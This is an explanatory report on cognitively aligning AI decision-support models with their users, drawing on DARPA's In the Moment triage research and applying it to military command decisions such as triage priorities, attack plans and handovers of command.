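# Aligning AI decision-support models cognitively with the decision makers who use them

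## What cognitive alignment between a model and its user means

An AI decision-support model takes a description of a situation and recommends what to do. Cognitive alignment is the degree to which the model weighs considerations and reaches decisions as its user does, or would with enough time and information. Most experiments on cognitive alignment in military settings come from In the Moment, a programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US armed forces. The programme began with medical triage, which means deciding which casualties to treat first when there are more than the medics can handle.

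*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) describes a case of this kind. A medic reaches a convenience store after a shooting and loads a badly wounded person into the ambulance, which has room for only one patient. Then the medic's partner reports a second patient inside, in equally serious condition. The police say the patient in the ambulance is an armed robber and the one in the store is the clerk he shot.

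Suppose one medic drives off with the robber, and another unloads him and takes the clerk. Both have assessed the injuries correctly, and nothing in the scenario settles which of them is right. A model that advises on the case still has to recommend one choice, so its builders must decide which medic it should resemble. Research on cognitive alignment explores the idea that the model should resemble whichever medic is using it.

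### Choices, reasons and attributes

A model can resemble its user in several ways. The simplest is decision alignment, where the model recommends the option the user favours. For example, the two agree if the user would keep the robber on board and the model recommends driving on.

They may still agree for different reasons. Perhaps the medic drives on because she does not abandon a patient she has begun to treat, while the model recommends it because medics should not judge who deserves care. Reason alignment means that a model justifies its recommendations by considerations the user holds important, and this model lacks it. The difference matters once the facts change. If the clerk's wounds were far worse than the robber's, a strong attachment to the current patient would still count in favour of driving on, but a refusal to judge patients would be no objection to unloading the robber.

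A model might also do the reverse, starting from the medic's own concern for continuity and recommending that the partner stay with the robber, so that his care continues while the ambulance takes the clerk. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) built advisers of both sorts for everyday dilemmas. In one example, a parent who puts family first is wondering whether to accept a promotion. An adviser that shares the parent's reasons but reaches the opposite decision recommends the promotion, because the parent can use the money to care for the children. Another reaches the parent's decision for different reasons, recommending keeping the family time because saying no now leaves the parent free for a bigger offer later.

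The third sense concerns the decision-maker attributes behind choices and reasons. These are lasting tendencies, such as risk aversion, that lead competent people to decide the same hard case differently. DARPA's *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), the announcement that invited bids for the programme, uses this term for both the outcomes people prefer and how they decide. Two attributes bear on the shooting. Hu and colleagues call the tendency to stay with current patients "continuing care" and the tendency to favour patients with more moral merit "moral desert".

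A single choice is poor evidence of an attribute. Hu and colleagues label the two options in the ambulance case only as high and low continuing care. But the patients are equally hurt, so even a medic who didn't care about continuity would need a reason to swap them, and the obvious reason is that the robber shot the clerk. A medic who unloads the robber may therefore be low on continuing care, high on moral desert, or both. A model that copied the wrong tendency would agree with that medic here but disagree in a case where nobody was to blame.

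In another of their scenarios, a model made the choice associated with an attribute but justified it largely on other grounds. Six casualties arrive at a field hospital where the medic has one inexperienced helper. The medic can treat three and leave three to the helper, which gives the first three a high chance of survival and the others a low one, or the two can work on all six together, which gives everyone a moderate chance. Hu and colleagues label the first plan as the risk-averse one, which makes sense if risk is measured by the spread in the number of survivors. If the chances are 90, 10 and 50 per cent, and each patient's fate is independent of the others', both plans save three people on average, but the variance in the number saved is 6 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.54 under the first plan and 6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.5 under the second. When Hu and colleagues prompted Llama 2, an older open model from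 Meta, to be highly risk averse, it picked the first plan. However, its stated justification was largely that sharing the patients would lower overall survival, which is a claim about the average that a medic with no aversion to risk could also make.

People's choices vary even when their attributes are stable. *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) describes a medic who wants to save as many lives as possible. The medic may start with the casualties who have the best odds, then switch to the most critical ones once enough others are safe. A model with the same priority could recommend switching earlier or later than the medic would, and their choices of patient would then differ even though they share the attribute.

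In practice, researchers infer a person's attributes from their choices. They give the person a series of probes, which are short scenarios with a forced choice, and use the responses to work out a profile, the person's set of measured attributes. An alignment score then measures how closely a model's choices match that profile. The score largely leaves out the reasons for those choices. In the experiments of Cohn and colleagues, participants saw the decisions of an unnamed decision maker without explanations.

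Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, set a stricter standard, under which a cognitively aligned system reasons as its user would given sufficient time and information, and reports that reasoning faithfully. Faithfulness is a separate requirement because a language model can give a justification that has little to do with how it reached its answer. The standard also leaves open which version of the user to copy. In one of the paper's examples, a physician would want an AI to allocate kidneys as the physician would "whilst calm and rested", which may differ from what the same physician does at the end of a night shift.

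### How it differs from value alignment and from accuracy

In most AI research, "alignment" means getting a system to act on human preferences, instructions or values in general. Developers typically train one model on judgements from many people, or train it to follow written principles. Cognitive alignment aims to fit a model to a particular user, so the target changes from one user to the next.

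A high alignment score does not make a recommendation ethically acceptable. *ALIGN* (2025), which describes software for steering language models by prompt, includes a triage case with an injured thief and a less badly injured person who had tried to stop him. The unsteered baseline model recommends treating the thief first because his injuries are worse. The aligned model, steered toward high moral desert, recommends treating the other person first and cites that person's greater "moral merit". A hospital that forbids staff to rank patients by their conduct would have to reject the second recommendation, however well it suited the medic who asked. Somebody therefore still has to decide which of a user's tendencies a model may copy.

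Cognitive alignment is distinct from accuracy. DARPA's *Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions* describes an attribute as something that shapes an expert's decisions "outside of their competence and expertise". A model can estimate blood loss perfectly without sharing any of the medic's priorities, and a model that shares all of them can still get the blood loss wrong and apply the medic's principles to an incorrect assessment of the patient. Keswani and colleagues do not offer alignment as a substitute for accuracy. When they asked 150 people which kind of AI they preferred, they stipulated that the systems were equally accurate.

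Measuring accuracy cannot settle the choice between the robber and the clerk, because there is no answer key to score against. DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) borrows a method from medical imaging to get around this. Radiologists often disagree about where an organ or a tumour ends, so researchers accept a computer-drawn boundary if it falls within the spread of boundaries that experts draw. The method carries over to triage fairly well, but it has the same limitation as in radiology, which is that a model that matches the experts will also repeat any mistake they all share.

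### Trust, reliance and delegation

Proponents of cognitive alignment hope that people will more readily use a model that decides as they would. DARPA's announcement uses the management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's definition of trust, which is a party's willingness "to be vulnerable to the actions of another", whether or not that party can monitor or control the other. Researchers usually measure trust by asking people to rate it. Reliance means following the model's advice. A medic may trust a model but never rely on it because regulations require a personal assessment. A medic may also rely on a model without trusting it much, because six casualties have just come in and there is no time to think.

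Delegation goes further, since the person lets the model decide in their place. Turek (2024), in *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program*, defines the trust studied in the programme as the willingness to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithm, and contrasts the programme's focus on human attributes with the usual reliance on error rates. Experimenters can count how often people delegate, but people can also refuse for reasons unrelated to how good they think the model is. For example, a hospital commander who will have to answer for a death may want to make the decision personally. In the study by Park and colleagues, people wanted none of the advisers in 12% of choices about which one to consult, and in 38% of choices about which one to let act on their behalf.

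Delegating does not always require close resemblance either. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* treats rational delegation as a balance between how far an agent shares one's values, how accurate its beliefs are, and which actions it can take. Delegating every kind of problem requires near-perfect alignment of values, but delegating one kind can be the best choice despite considerable misalignment if the agent knows more or can do more.

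*From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026) distinguishes trust, a person's psychological attitude, from trustworthiness, the properties of the model that give rise to it. Cohn and colleagues go further and use the alignment score as a measure of trustworthiness. This assumes that alignment makes a model deserve trust, which still needs to be shown. A familiar style of deciding may well make people trust a model without making the model deserve it. Warranted trust rises and falls with how good the model's advice is, which an alignment score does not measure.

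The importance of cognitive alignment depends on the model's role. The model may recommend a decision and leave the choice to the medic, prepare a decision for the medic to approve, or act while the medic watches and can step in. It may also act with no human review, which the military calls "human off the loop". In the Moment started with this last role, and its 2022 announcement ruled out approaches that need a person to make or supervise the difficult decisions. Its results therefore need some care when applied to a model that only advises, because the user can still reject a recommendation that seems wrong.

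### DARPA's In the Moment programme

DARPA launched the programme in March 2022 to find a basis for trusting algorithms where no right answer exists. It defines a difficult decision as one where trusted decision makers frequently disagree, nobody can establish a correct answer, and uncertainty, time pressure, scarce resources and conflicting values complicate the choice. DARPA imagined two uses. In one, soldiers with little medical training carry a triage system modelled on a group of experts, who need not agree. In the other, a system follows the priorities of one senior surgeon who commands a field hospital and would probably be accountable for the system's decisions.

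DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023) names the programme's teams. Raytheon BBN and Soar Technology measure the attributes of human decision makers. Kitware and Parallax Advanced Research build the models. CACI runs the evaluation, while the University of Maryland's Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security and the Institute for Defense Analyses handle law, ethics and policy. By then Turek, the programme manager, also expected the programme to support semi-automated systems that a person can override.

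The original plan was for 24 months on triage in small units, with models matched to a group of experts, and then 18 months on mass-casualty events, with models matched to individuals. According to Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026), the second phase instead deals with cybersecurity, where the competing priorities are keeping data secret, keeping it intact and keeping systems running. Kitware also reports that DARPA wants people to delegate 85% of decisions to AI, up from 60% in the first phase. DARPA's current programme page, *In the Moment*, describes the aim as aligning "super intelligence" to individual humans, though the triage trials used ordinary language models and systems that retrieve past cases.

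The move to cybersecurity is the programme's first real test outside medicine. Cohn and colleagues expect their methods to carry over to command and control, rules of engagement and disaster relief, but their experiments cover only triage. Pfaff gives some reason to think the underlying problem is general. A commander can check whether a model has identified a vehicle correctly but cannot check a forecast of enemy intent in advance, and a failed plan may still have been the best one available. His remedy, "cognitive fit", differs from cognitive alignment because it concerns whether people and machines together suit their environment. A model that matches its commander's reasoning could worsen that fit if the commander has misread the situation.

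Most of the evidence on triage comes from the programme's own contractors. Hu and colleagues work for Kitware, Raytheon BBN and Kairos Research, and most of Cohn's team works for Soar Technology. *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, a set of slides by the programme's evaluators, reports that closer alignment predicted more trust among military medics. DARPA barred the evaluating company from also measuring attributes or building models, but McVay, de Visser and their co-authors on the slides include researchers from Kitware and Raytheon BBN. Park and colleagues work outside the programme, but they studied everyday dilemmas. Keswani and colleagues are also at universities, but they cite papers by McVay and by Summerville for their claims about trust in military triage. Summerville works for Kairos Research and has co-authored work with both Hu and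 McVay.

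## Deciding which command decisions call for an aligned model

Matching a model to its user takes effort, and for many questions it would make the advice worse. For example, a route planner matched to a colonel who underestimates distances would underestimate them too. A sensible first test of whether a decision calls for an aligned model is whether anyone can check the model's output against a right answer.

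### Puzzles and mysteries

Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, borrows the distinction between puzzles and mysteries from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. A puzzle has a right answer, and more data and computing power often bring people closer to it. Pfaff's battlefield examples include identifying a type of vehicle and matching a signal to a known emitter. A mystery, such as what the enemy intends, can stay uncertain no matter how much data arrives.

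One scene in the monograph contains both a puzzle and a mystery. Sensors detect what appear to be armoured vehicles in a contested valley, too spread out for a defence and too irregularly placed for an attack. Whether they are armoured vehicles is a puzzle, because an analyst can check the imagery. Why they have spread out is a mystery. The formation may be a feint, or it may be protecting something valuable nearby, such as air defences, and the staff could monitor signals and supply movements for hours without ruling out either.

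"Mystery" covers two different problems, though. According to the monograph, a mystery may have a solution that nobody can recognise as such, while Pfaff writes in his shorter commentary that mysteries have no objectively correct solution. Enemy intent is a hidden fact, since the enemy commander has ordered something and a captured document might later reveal it. The question of how to respond may have no correct answer, because two competent commanders who had read that document could still disagree about how many soldiers to risk.

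A commander may benefit considerably from a model that reflects their priorities about losses and time, but gains little from one that repeats their guess about the enemy. The lack of a checkable answer is therefore not enough to justify aligning a model.

### What a record of accuracy can support

The usual reason for trusting a model is that it is reliable. Pfaff lists four grounds for judging a model reliable: tests showing that it gives correct results, robustness across varied conditions, a history of successes and failures in use, and expert judgement about whether its assumptions are sound.

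For vehicle recognition, all four work well. Suppose testers show a model 1,000 images whose contents they know, and it labels 950 correctly. If the images are a random sample of what the model will meet in service, its true accuracy very probably lies between 93.6 and 96.4 per cent. The testers can repeat the exercise in rain, in dust and at night. Later, operators can compare the model's labels with the imagery and retrain it where it goes wrong, and experts can investigate the mistakes. People can therefore form a fairly precise expectation of how the model will perform on the next vehicle.

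The expectation holds only while conditions stay similar. Pfaff describes a classifier that seemed to tell huskies from wolves but had learned to detect snow in the background. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, that looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. War is likely to be harder still. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) argues that commercial AI depends on orderly institutional conditions that may be absent in war. An enemy who learns which features a classifier relies on will also try to hide them. People can at least discover these failures, because there is a right answer to check the model's output against.

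Pfaff reports an argument by Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because operators stop paying attention, while a system that fails more often keeps them alert.

Each of the four grounds gives less support when the decision concerns a plan. Testers have no correct answer to check a course of action against. They can play it out in a wargame, but the result depends on how the game's designers expect the enemy to behave. Robustness is hard to establish because past performance, as Pfaff notes, gives little assurance in novel situations, and the enemy's reaction to a plan adds to the novelty.

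History is also less helpful, because a single outcome is weak evidence about the decision behind it. Pfaff points out that a successful plan may rest on a spurious correlation. If a model's plans succeeded 70 per cent of the time and the staff's own plans 55 per cent, an army would need to carry out about 160 comparable operations under each adviser to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. A commander also carries out only one plan at a time, so nobody learns how the rejected plan would have turned out.

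People may disagree about what counts as success, such as whether it is better to take a bridge a day late with few losses or on time with many. Pfaff cites eight criteria for a good decision from Peters and colleagues, including timeliness, completeness and contribution to the mission, but someone still has to decide how much each one counts.

Forecasts are an intermediate case. People can test a model's forecasts by checking many of them against what happened. If a model gave each of 100 sites an 80 per cent chance of having a supply depot and only 40 had one, its forecasts were badly wrong. As Pfaff argues, a single empty site doesn't refute the claim "there is probably a supply depot here". But Pfaff's description of generative models' conclusions as "ultimately untestable" is too strong for forecasts whose outcomes are soon known. It is closer to the truth for rare events, such as a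 first use of chemical weapons, because there aren't enough similar cases to check.

Current AI also seems weaker on open-ended problems, or at least people know less about how well it handles them. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable results and on open-ended ones. Pfaff thinks mysteries call for abductive reasoning (inferring the most plausible explanation from incomplete evidence). According to Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, abductive reasoning is one of several abilities that current AI benchmarks largely fail to measure.

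### When agreement stands in for accuracy

Expert judgement is the ground that holds up best, but experts judging plans have little to go on except their own experience. Pfaff warns that trust built this way can reinforce people's biases and lead them to misread situations and miss opportunities. Suppose the commander watching the valley was fooled by a feint last month and now tends to see feints everywhere. A model that has learned this tendency also calls the formation a feint. The commander grows more confident and the staff stop looking for air defences, although no new evidence has come in.

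This is a serious problem for cognitive alignment, yet Pfaff's own proposal includes something close to it. He adopts "cognitive resonance" from Putnoki and Orosz, who define it as the match, from 0 to 1, between a system's recommendations and the decision maker's "evolving preferences and expectations". An aligned model is meant to follow the commander's preferences about acceptable losses, but if it also follows the commander's expectations about the enemy, it produces the false confidence Pfaff warns against.

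### What people say they want

Keswani and colleagues tried to find out when people want an AI to reason in a human way. They recruited 150 people in the United States through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, and excluded eight who finished unusually quickly or slowly. Participants read about three imaginary kinds of AI:

- Process-Hidden AI could not accurately tell them how it had reached its output.
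- Machine-Reasoning AI could, but its reasoning might feel foreign to human ways of thinking.
- Human-Reasoning AI could too, and its reasoning mirrored how "a thoughtful, informed person" would approach the problem.

When told to assume that all three types of AI were equally accurate, 86.6 per cent of participants could imagine a situation in which they would prefer Human-Reasoning AI. Participants then chose between the three for 16 tasks. A statistically significant majority chose Human-Reasoning AI for five of them, including advice on moral dilemmas, the allocation of scarce medical resources, bail and military targeting. Participants leaned toward Machine-Reasoning AI for software faults, investment risk and card fraud. They were least likely to have a preference when the task was something like forecasting the weather or scheduling meetings.

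The pattern roughly follows whether a question has a checkable answer. Keswani and colleagues asked separately about directing a missile to its target and deciding who the target should be. "Military targeting" most naturally refers to the choice of target, the one of the two that involves a moral judgement.

The result is weaker evidence for cognitive alignment than it appears, because Human-Reasoning AI mirrored a thoughtful, informed person, who might not reason like the participant. The wording may also have swayed people, since "thoughtful" sounds more flattering than "foreign".

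Later questions in the survey concerned a self-driving car in an unavoidable crash and an AI that allocates kidneys. Over a quarter of participants considered it essential that the AI decide as they would with enough time and information, and another quarter considered this very desirable. Keswani and colleagues also had participants rank six systems whose decisions matched the participants' own equally often. The usual favourite was an AI that reasoned as they would want to, was easy to understand and let them modify its reasoning.

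The comparison between high and low stakes is less encouraging for alignment. On a scale from 0 to 5, participants said that an AI deciding as they would want increased their trust by 0.37 points more in high-stakes situations than in low-stakes ones. The difference was 0.65 for accuracy, 0.76 for correcting the user's own errors and biases, and 0.80 for a clear explanation. People seem to want all four qualities more when a decision is serious, but the increase was smallest for an AI that decides as they would want. Many also want an AI that corrects their biases, which a faithful copy of their reasoning would not do.

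The participants were members of the public making no real decision, so the results apply to commanders only loosely. Some questions asked participants about decisions that would be made about them. One asked about an AI determining "your eligibility for parole or bail", and a defendant may want human-like reasoning for different reasons than a judge would. Nobody who answered the missile question would have to account for the strike, so the majority's answer is better evidence of what the public would accept from a targeting system than of what an officer would rely on. The questions also measured hypothetical preferences, not trust or reliance.

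The survey establishes that some demand for human-like reasoning remains when performance is equal, which is a good reason to put the same questions to officers. Keswani and colleagues cite some evidence from professionals. Summerville and colleagues found that military triage experts were more likely to trust an AI, and to delegate to it, if they thought it made medical decisions as they would. In another study, Air Force pilots worried that AI rationales would be impossible to interpret and would confuse teams. But a clear explanation of unfamiliar reasoning might ease that worry just as well as an aligned model would.

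### The case for going by performance

Korteling and colleagues, whom Keswani and colleagues quote, hold that people should base their trust in AI mainly on "its objective performance". In *Alien Oracles*, Hill and Blair (2025) apply a similar view to command and go further, arguing that an AI's most creative advice will also be the hardest for commanders to understand.

Their historical example is the Vicksburg campaign of 1863. Ulysses Grant proposed to leave his supply lines, march deep into enemy territory and attack the city from the rear. William Sherman, an able general under his command, thought the plan reckless and predicted defeat, but it worked. A model aligned with Sherman would presumably have advised against the plan, and Sherman would have found its reasons convincing. Hill and Blair expect AI to produce more plans like Grant's, because systems that learn by playing against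 themselves are free of human habits. When the Go program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol, Go masters dismissed one of its moves as a mistake, but it proved pivotal.

A commander who insists on familiar reasoning may reject the advice that could have helped most. Keswani and colleagues cite work by Wilder and colleagues in which an AI's different approach caught errors that people miss, although they also cite contrary evidence. Asking an AI for its reasons also takes time, and Hill and Blair point to a simulated Taiwan crisis in which leaders slowed down to question the AI's logic. They doubt that the answers would reflect the AI's actual reasoning closely enough to justify the delay.

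They would base trust on results and on agreement between AIs that different teams have developed independently. Artillery crews already do something similar, firing only when separate calculations of the aim match within a tolerance. If the AIs disagreed, a person would find out why.

This is a strong argument wherever someone can measure performance, but its examples don't carry over well to plans. Go has fixed rules and an undisputed winner, so AlphaGo could earn trust much as a vehicle classifier does. Artillery observers can see where the shell lands. Vicksburg happened only once, and Pfaff suggests that Grant may have been gambling under political pressure. A plan with a one-in-three chance of success will sometimes succeed, so a fair count would have to include the bold plans that ended in disaster. Hill and Blair also note that Sherman knew and trusted Grant, so even in their own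 example Sherman did not rely on results alone.

Agreement between AIs could help determine a hidden fact, such as the enemy's intent, if their errors are independent, but it can't establish how many casualties a bridge is worth. Five models may give the same answer to that question simply because they had similar training.

In reply to the objection, Keswani and colleagues agree that accuracy is one of the most important grounds for trust and that many uses of AI don't need cognitive alignment. But they add that some people want an AI that thinks like them, and they see no principled reason why such an AI must be less accurate. Everett, Claessens and colleagues reviewed research on trust in AI and likewise found that trust is about morality as well as performance. Both replies mostly describe what people want or do, whereas Korteling and colleagues discuss what people ought to do.

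Judging a model's performance requires a standard. When a decision depends on how to weigh losses against time, a good adviser recommends what the commander would choose with accurate information, so alignment is part of good performance.

The reply is weaker when the models differ in accuracy, as they usually will. Keswani and colleagues concede that a dramatic difference could justify choosing the more accurate tool, and their survey ruled out such differences. Suppose an aligned model assesses the facts correctly in 70 per cent of cases and then always recommends what the commander would want. A rival assesses them correctly in 90 per cent of cases, and in 90 per cent of those it recommends what the commander would want. If a wrong assessment always spoils the advice, the aligned model gives good advice 70 per cent of the time and the rival 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent. The aligned model would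 be the better adviser only if the rival departed from the commander's priorities in more than 22 per cent of the cases it assessed correctly.

Often nobody has to choose between them. The more accurate model can estimate the losses and timings, and the aligned model can weigh them.

### Sorting a decision

Most command decisions contain several questions, and a staff can send them to different models:

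1. Separate what the decision maker needs to know from what they need to weigh.
2. If people can check an answer, and have checked enough similar ones to build a record, use the most accurate model and keep checking it.
3. If a fact or forecast matters but nobody can check it in time, get independent estimates with stated probabilities, and don't match them to the user's expectations.
4. If competent people would still disagree after agreeing on the facts, see whether law, orders or medical protocol settles the matter. If not, consider an aligned model, and give it the best available estimates to work from.

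A logistics estimate is mostly factual. If 200 vehicles each burn 1.2 litres of fuel per kilometre, a move of 120 kilometres takes 28,800 litres, and the staff can check the figure against actual consumption afterwards. The model has to calculate the figure rather than guess it. Pfaff writes that Scale Donovan, an AI planning assistant, lacks the tools to calculate movement rates and would guess instead. The reserve is the part that requires judgment. One commander may want 30 per cent extra fuel and another only 10, because more tankers mean a longer convoy to protect.

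In the triage case of the robber and the clerk, the most accurate model should assess how severely each patient is injured. Hospitals see enough similar wounds to build a record, though that record may not apply in a field station. Once the medic knows the two are equally hurt, the choice depends on continuity of care and moral merit. If protocol forbids judging patients by their conduct, the medic can't consider merit. An aligned model could still help with continuity, as long as the medical service accepts that medics may differ about it.

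A choice between courses of action is harder, because it depends on estimates that nobody can check in advance. Suppose a frontal attack has an 80 per cent chance of taking a bridge, with 60 expected casualties, and a flanking attack has a 60 per cent chance, with 20. The frontal attack is 20 percentage points more likely to succeed, but with 40 more expected casualties. It is therefore the better choice only if the commander thinks the bridge is worth more than 40 ÷ 0.2 = 200 casualties. An aligned model could apply the commander's own figure, within limits set by higher command.

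The estimates need to be checked separately. If the frontal attack's real chance is 70 per cent, the threshold doubles to 400 casualties, and even a model that matched the commander's priorities perfectly would recommend the wrong attack if the commander's figure lay between 200 and 400. Triage experiments offer little guidance on this problem because they don't involve an opponent who adapts to defeat the plan.

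## Choosing whose judgement to match, and in what respects

In the bridge example, the frontal attack is better only for someone who values the bridge at more than 200 casualties. Suppose the battalion commander values it at 300 and the officer about to replace her values it at 150. If both models use the same estimates, the one matched to her recommends the frontal attack and the one matched to him recommends the flank. Whoever sets up the model has to choose which officer to match, and then how much of that officer's judgement to copy.

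### Whose judgement

The current commander is the obvious person to match, because she answers for the result and can tell the staff when the model has her priorities wrong. But the model also copies her idiosyncrasies, and her soldiers bear the consequences.

Matching a trusted expert makes more sense than matching the user when the user lacks training. McVay and colleagues describe In the Moment as setting an AI to "the way that a particular expert would decide", and a soldier who knows only first aid would gain little from a model that copied his own hesitations. But while a trauma surgeon's experience qualifies her to judge who will survive an hour's wait, it doesn't obviously qualify her to decide how much gunfire a medic should run through to reach a patient. DARPA defines attributes as lying outside competence, so a soldier who uses the surgeon's profile also gets her attitude to danger,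 which her skill gives him no reason to prefer.

The method of combining a staff's judgements can change the model's recommendation. Suppose three officers value the bridge at 100, 150 and 500 casualties. The mean is 250, so a model matched to it recommends the frontal attack, which two of the three would reject. The median is 150, so a model matched to it recommends the flank. With the mean, one officer with an extreme view can outweigh the others, while the median doesn't reflect how far his estimate is from theirs. If the staff don't choose a method, a programmer will. It may be more useful to show the commander all three recommendations, because she would probably want to know that her officers disagree.

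An organisation can also write down a standard of its own. Bricknell (2026), in *Clinical Partnering*, examines a case based on a news report from Afghanistan. Under coalition policy, wounded local police and soldiers normally went to the host nation's military hospital, where care was worse. A helicopter crew took one patient to the coalition hospital anyway, and told a reporter that the care there was better. A model matched to the crew would have recommended a different hospital from one matched to the policy.

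Bricknell, who was Surgeon General of the UK Defence Medical Services, thinks the policy can be ethical even though some patients will probably do worse under it. Coalition clinicians were working in the local hospital to train its staff, and the staff needed patients in order to improve. It is unclear whether anyone had explained this to the crews. Bricknell wants the reasons recorded, perhaps with an external ethical review, and he wants crews to have authority to divert in an extreme emergency. Outsiders can review a written policy like this more easily than one medic's habits, but a policy gives little help with the difficult decisions that In the Moment set out to study.

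For some medical decisions, the patient may be the right person to match. McVay and colleagues list support for patient advocates as a possible use, with the patient's lifestyle and treatment priorities considered in the decision. Matching the patient could work for choices about that patient's own care, but not for deciding who goes first when several patients need the same surgeon.

For most command decisions, the organisation's standard can sensibly set limits, and the person accountable for the decision can set priorities within them.

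### When command changes hands or people share a system

Commanders rotate, fall ill and die, and armies expect successors to take over at short notice. Under *mission command*, commanders tell subordinates the purpose of an operation and let them decide how to achieve it. According to *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, this requires all decision makers to share an ethos and tactical frameworks, and any successor to grasp the mission's purpose immediately.

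A personal profile makes this harder. If the battalion's model keeps the old commander's figure of 300, it will go on recommending the frontal attack to a successor who would have chosen the flank. He may mistake a recommendation based on his predecessor's preferences for a judgement about the enemy. The staff can't switch to his profile if nobody has measured him, which is likely if he was commanding a company an hour ago.

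At the handover, the staff could fill the gap by resetting the model to the organisation's standard, labelling each recommendation with the profile behind it, and rerunning the plans already under way. If the bridge is worth 220 casualties under that standard, the model still recommends the frontal attack. If it is worth only 180, the recommendation changes, which shows the new commander that the plan depended on his predecessor's priorities. He might still keep the plan, because changing direction once troops are moving could lead to more deaths than either plan would have.

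A shared system can also produce conflicting plans. Pfaff describes AI as redistributing cognitive work across a network of people, data and tools, so several officers may consult one system about parts of the same decision. If the logistics officer's profile adds a reserve of 30 per cent to the move that needs 28,800 litres of fuel, and the operations officer's adds 10 per cent, one will plan for 37,440 litres and the other for 31,680. The convoy cannot be the right size for both plans. The system should take the reserve from the officer responsible for setting it, regardless of who makes the query.

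Separate profiles can also work badly in combination. McVay and colleagues measure an attribute called "search or stay", the tendency to look for more casualties instead of treating the ones already found. Two medics who lean toward searching might both be advised to move on, leaving nobody with the wounded. Each recommendation would suit the medic who received it, but a competent team leader would overrule one of them. In the trials with medics, individuals judged the models, so the results offer little evidence about how a team would fare.

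### Decisions or reasons

Once builders have chosen a person, they can match that person's decisions, reasons or both. In a study partly funded by DARPA, Park and colleagues tested which of these options people want. They gave 121 people in the United States and Britain a 21-item questionnaire about their values. Participants then read eight everyday dilemmas, each setting two values against each other. One dilemma was whether to go to a close friend's birthday party (benevolence) or stay home to prepare a presentation for work (achievement).

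Three AI advisers answered every dilemma. The reason-aligned adviser argued from the participant's values but recommended the other option. The decision-aligned adviser recommended the participant's option but argued from different values. The fully aligned adviser argued from the participant's values and recommended the participant's option.

Participants chose which adviser they would want to ask about a similar decision of their own. They picked the reason-aligned adviser 40 per cent of the time, the fully aligned one 31 per cent and the decision-aligned one 29 per cent. Park and colleagues suggest that people may value an alternative that starts from what they already care about.

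The design doesn't exclude a simpler explanation. Two of the advisers recommended the option that the participant's questionnaire favoured, and one recommended the other option. Suppose participants ignored the reasons, wanted the questionnaire's option 60 per cent of the time, and chose at random between the two advisers who recommended it. Those two advisers would each be chosen 30 per cent of the time and the third 40 per cent, which is almost exactly the result. Park and colleagues inferred each person's favoured option from the questionnaire, and acknowledge that the person might actually decide differently.

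The clearest test of whether a model's reasons matter to people also showed little effect. The fully aligned and decision-aligned advisers made the same recommendation for different reasons, and their shares differed by only 1.9 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The 40 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence that people want a model to have the same reasons as they do, and better evidence that they don't insist on a model that recommends whatever their measured values imply.

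In the last part of the study, participants considered the same advisers for new tasks without seeing what the advisers would recommend. For each of six tasks, such as apologising to someone or screening job candidates, they chose which adviser to consult and, separately, which to let act for them. They also decided whether to let an adviser draft replies to messages from five friends. When participants did choose an adviser, the reason-aligned one no longer led. The gap between it and the fully aligned adviser shifted by 12.9 percentage points in favour of the fully aligned one, but no adviser was reliably ahead in the new tasks.

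The bigger change was in how often people wanted no adviser at all, which rose from 12 per cent for consulting to 27 per cent for drafting and 38 per cent for acting. Consulting and acting involved the same six tasks, so the tasks can't explain the difference between them. Drafting involved other situations, so its figure is harder to compare. Of the 121 participants, 28 never let any adviser act for them.

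Participants with stronger preferences between the competing values were also more likely to refuse help with drafting. The third with the strongest preferences turned down every adviser in 41 per cent of drafting choices, compared with 16 per cent for the third with the weakest. A commander with firm priorities might therefore be easy to profile but reluctant to use the result. The analysis was exploratory, though, and the pattern was not statistically significant for choices about letting an adviser act.

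The choices were hypothetical, and none involved casualties or time pressure, so the study only suggests hypotheses about triage or command. One is that a model that only advises can acceptably disagree with its user. A staff officer who starts from the commander's priorities and argues for the other attack is useful, and the commander can still say no. If the model acts alone, its decision has to be one the commander would accept, though its reasons still matter if the facts change.

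Builders also have to decide how much detail to match. Keswani and colleagues point out that some users may care about which facts a model weighs, and others about which principles it applies. They suggest concentrating on the considerations people consciously use in a specific decision. For the bridge, these might be losses, time and the chance of success. It is much easier to ask a commander about these than about her general way of thinking.

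### The person as they act or as they would want to act

A commander on her third night without sleep may value the bridge differently than she would when rested. A model matched to her exhausted judgement will tend to repeat the mistakes she makes in that state, while one matched to her rested judgement will disagree with her at those moments, when a second opinion is most valuable. This is a good argument for the "calm and rested" standard in Keswani and colleagues' kidney example.

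Nobody can observe how a rested commander would decide in the middle of a battle. Researchers can study her decisions in a quiet room, but they have to assume that her priorities there are the ones she would want to apply under fire. Some changes in her decisions during battle may also reflect learning. If she becomes more cautious after watching her soldiers cross open ground, the cause could be fatigue or experience. After she has rested, she is probably the best person to judge which it was.

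A related problem arises when people's stated principles conflict with their choices. Keswani and colleagues give the example of a hiring manager who claims to value educational diversity but strongly favours candidates with degrees from elite universities. Machine learning has traditionally relied on the choices, but Keswani and colleagues argue that people will trust and delegate to a system only if it reflects reasoning they endorse.

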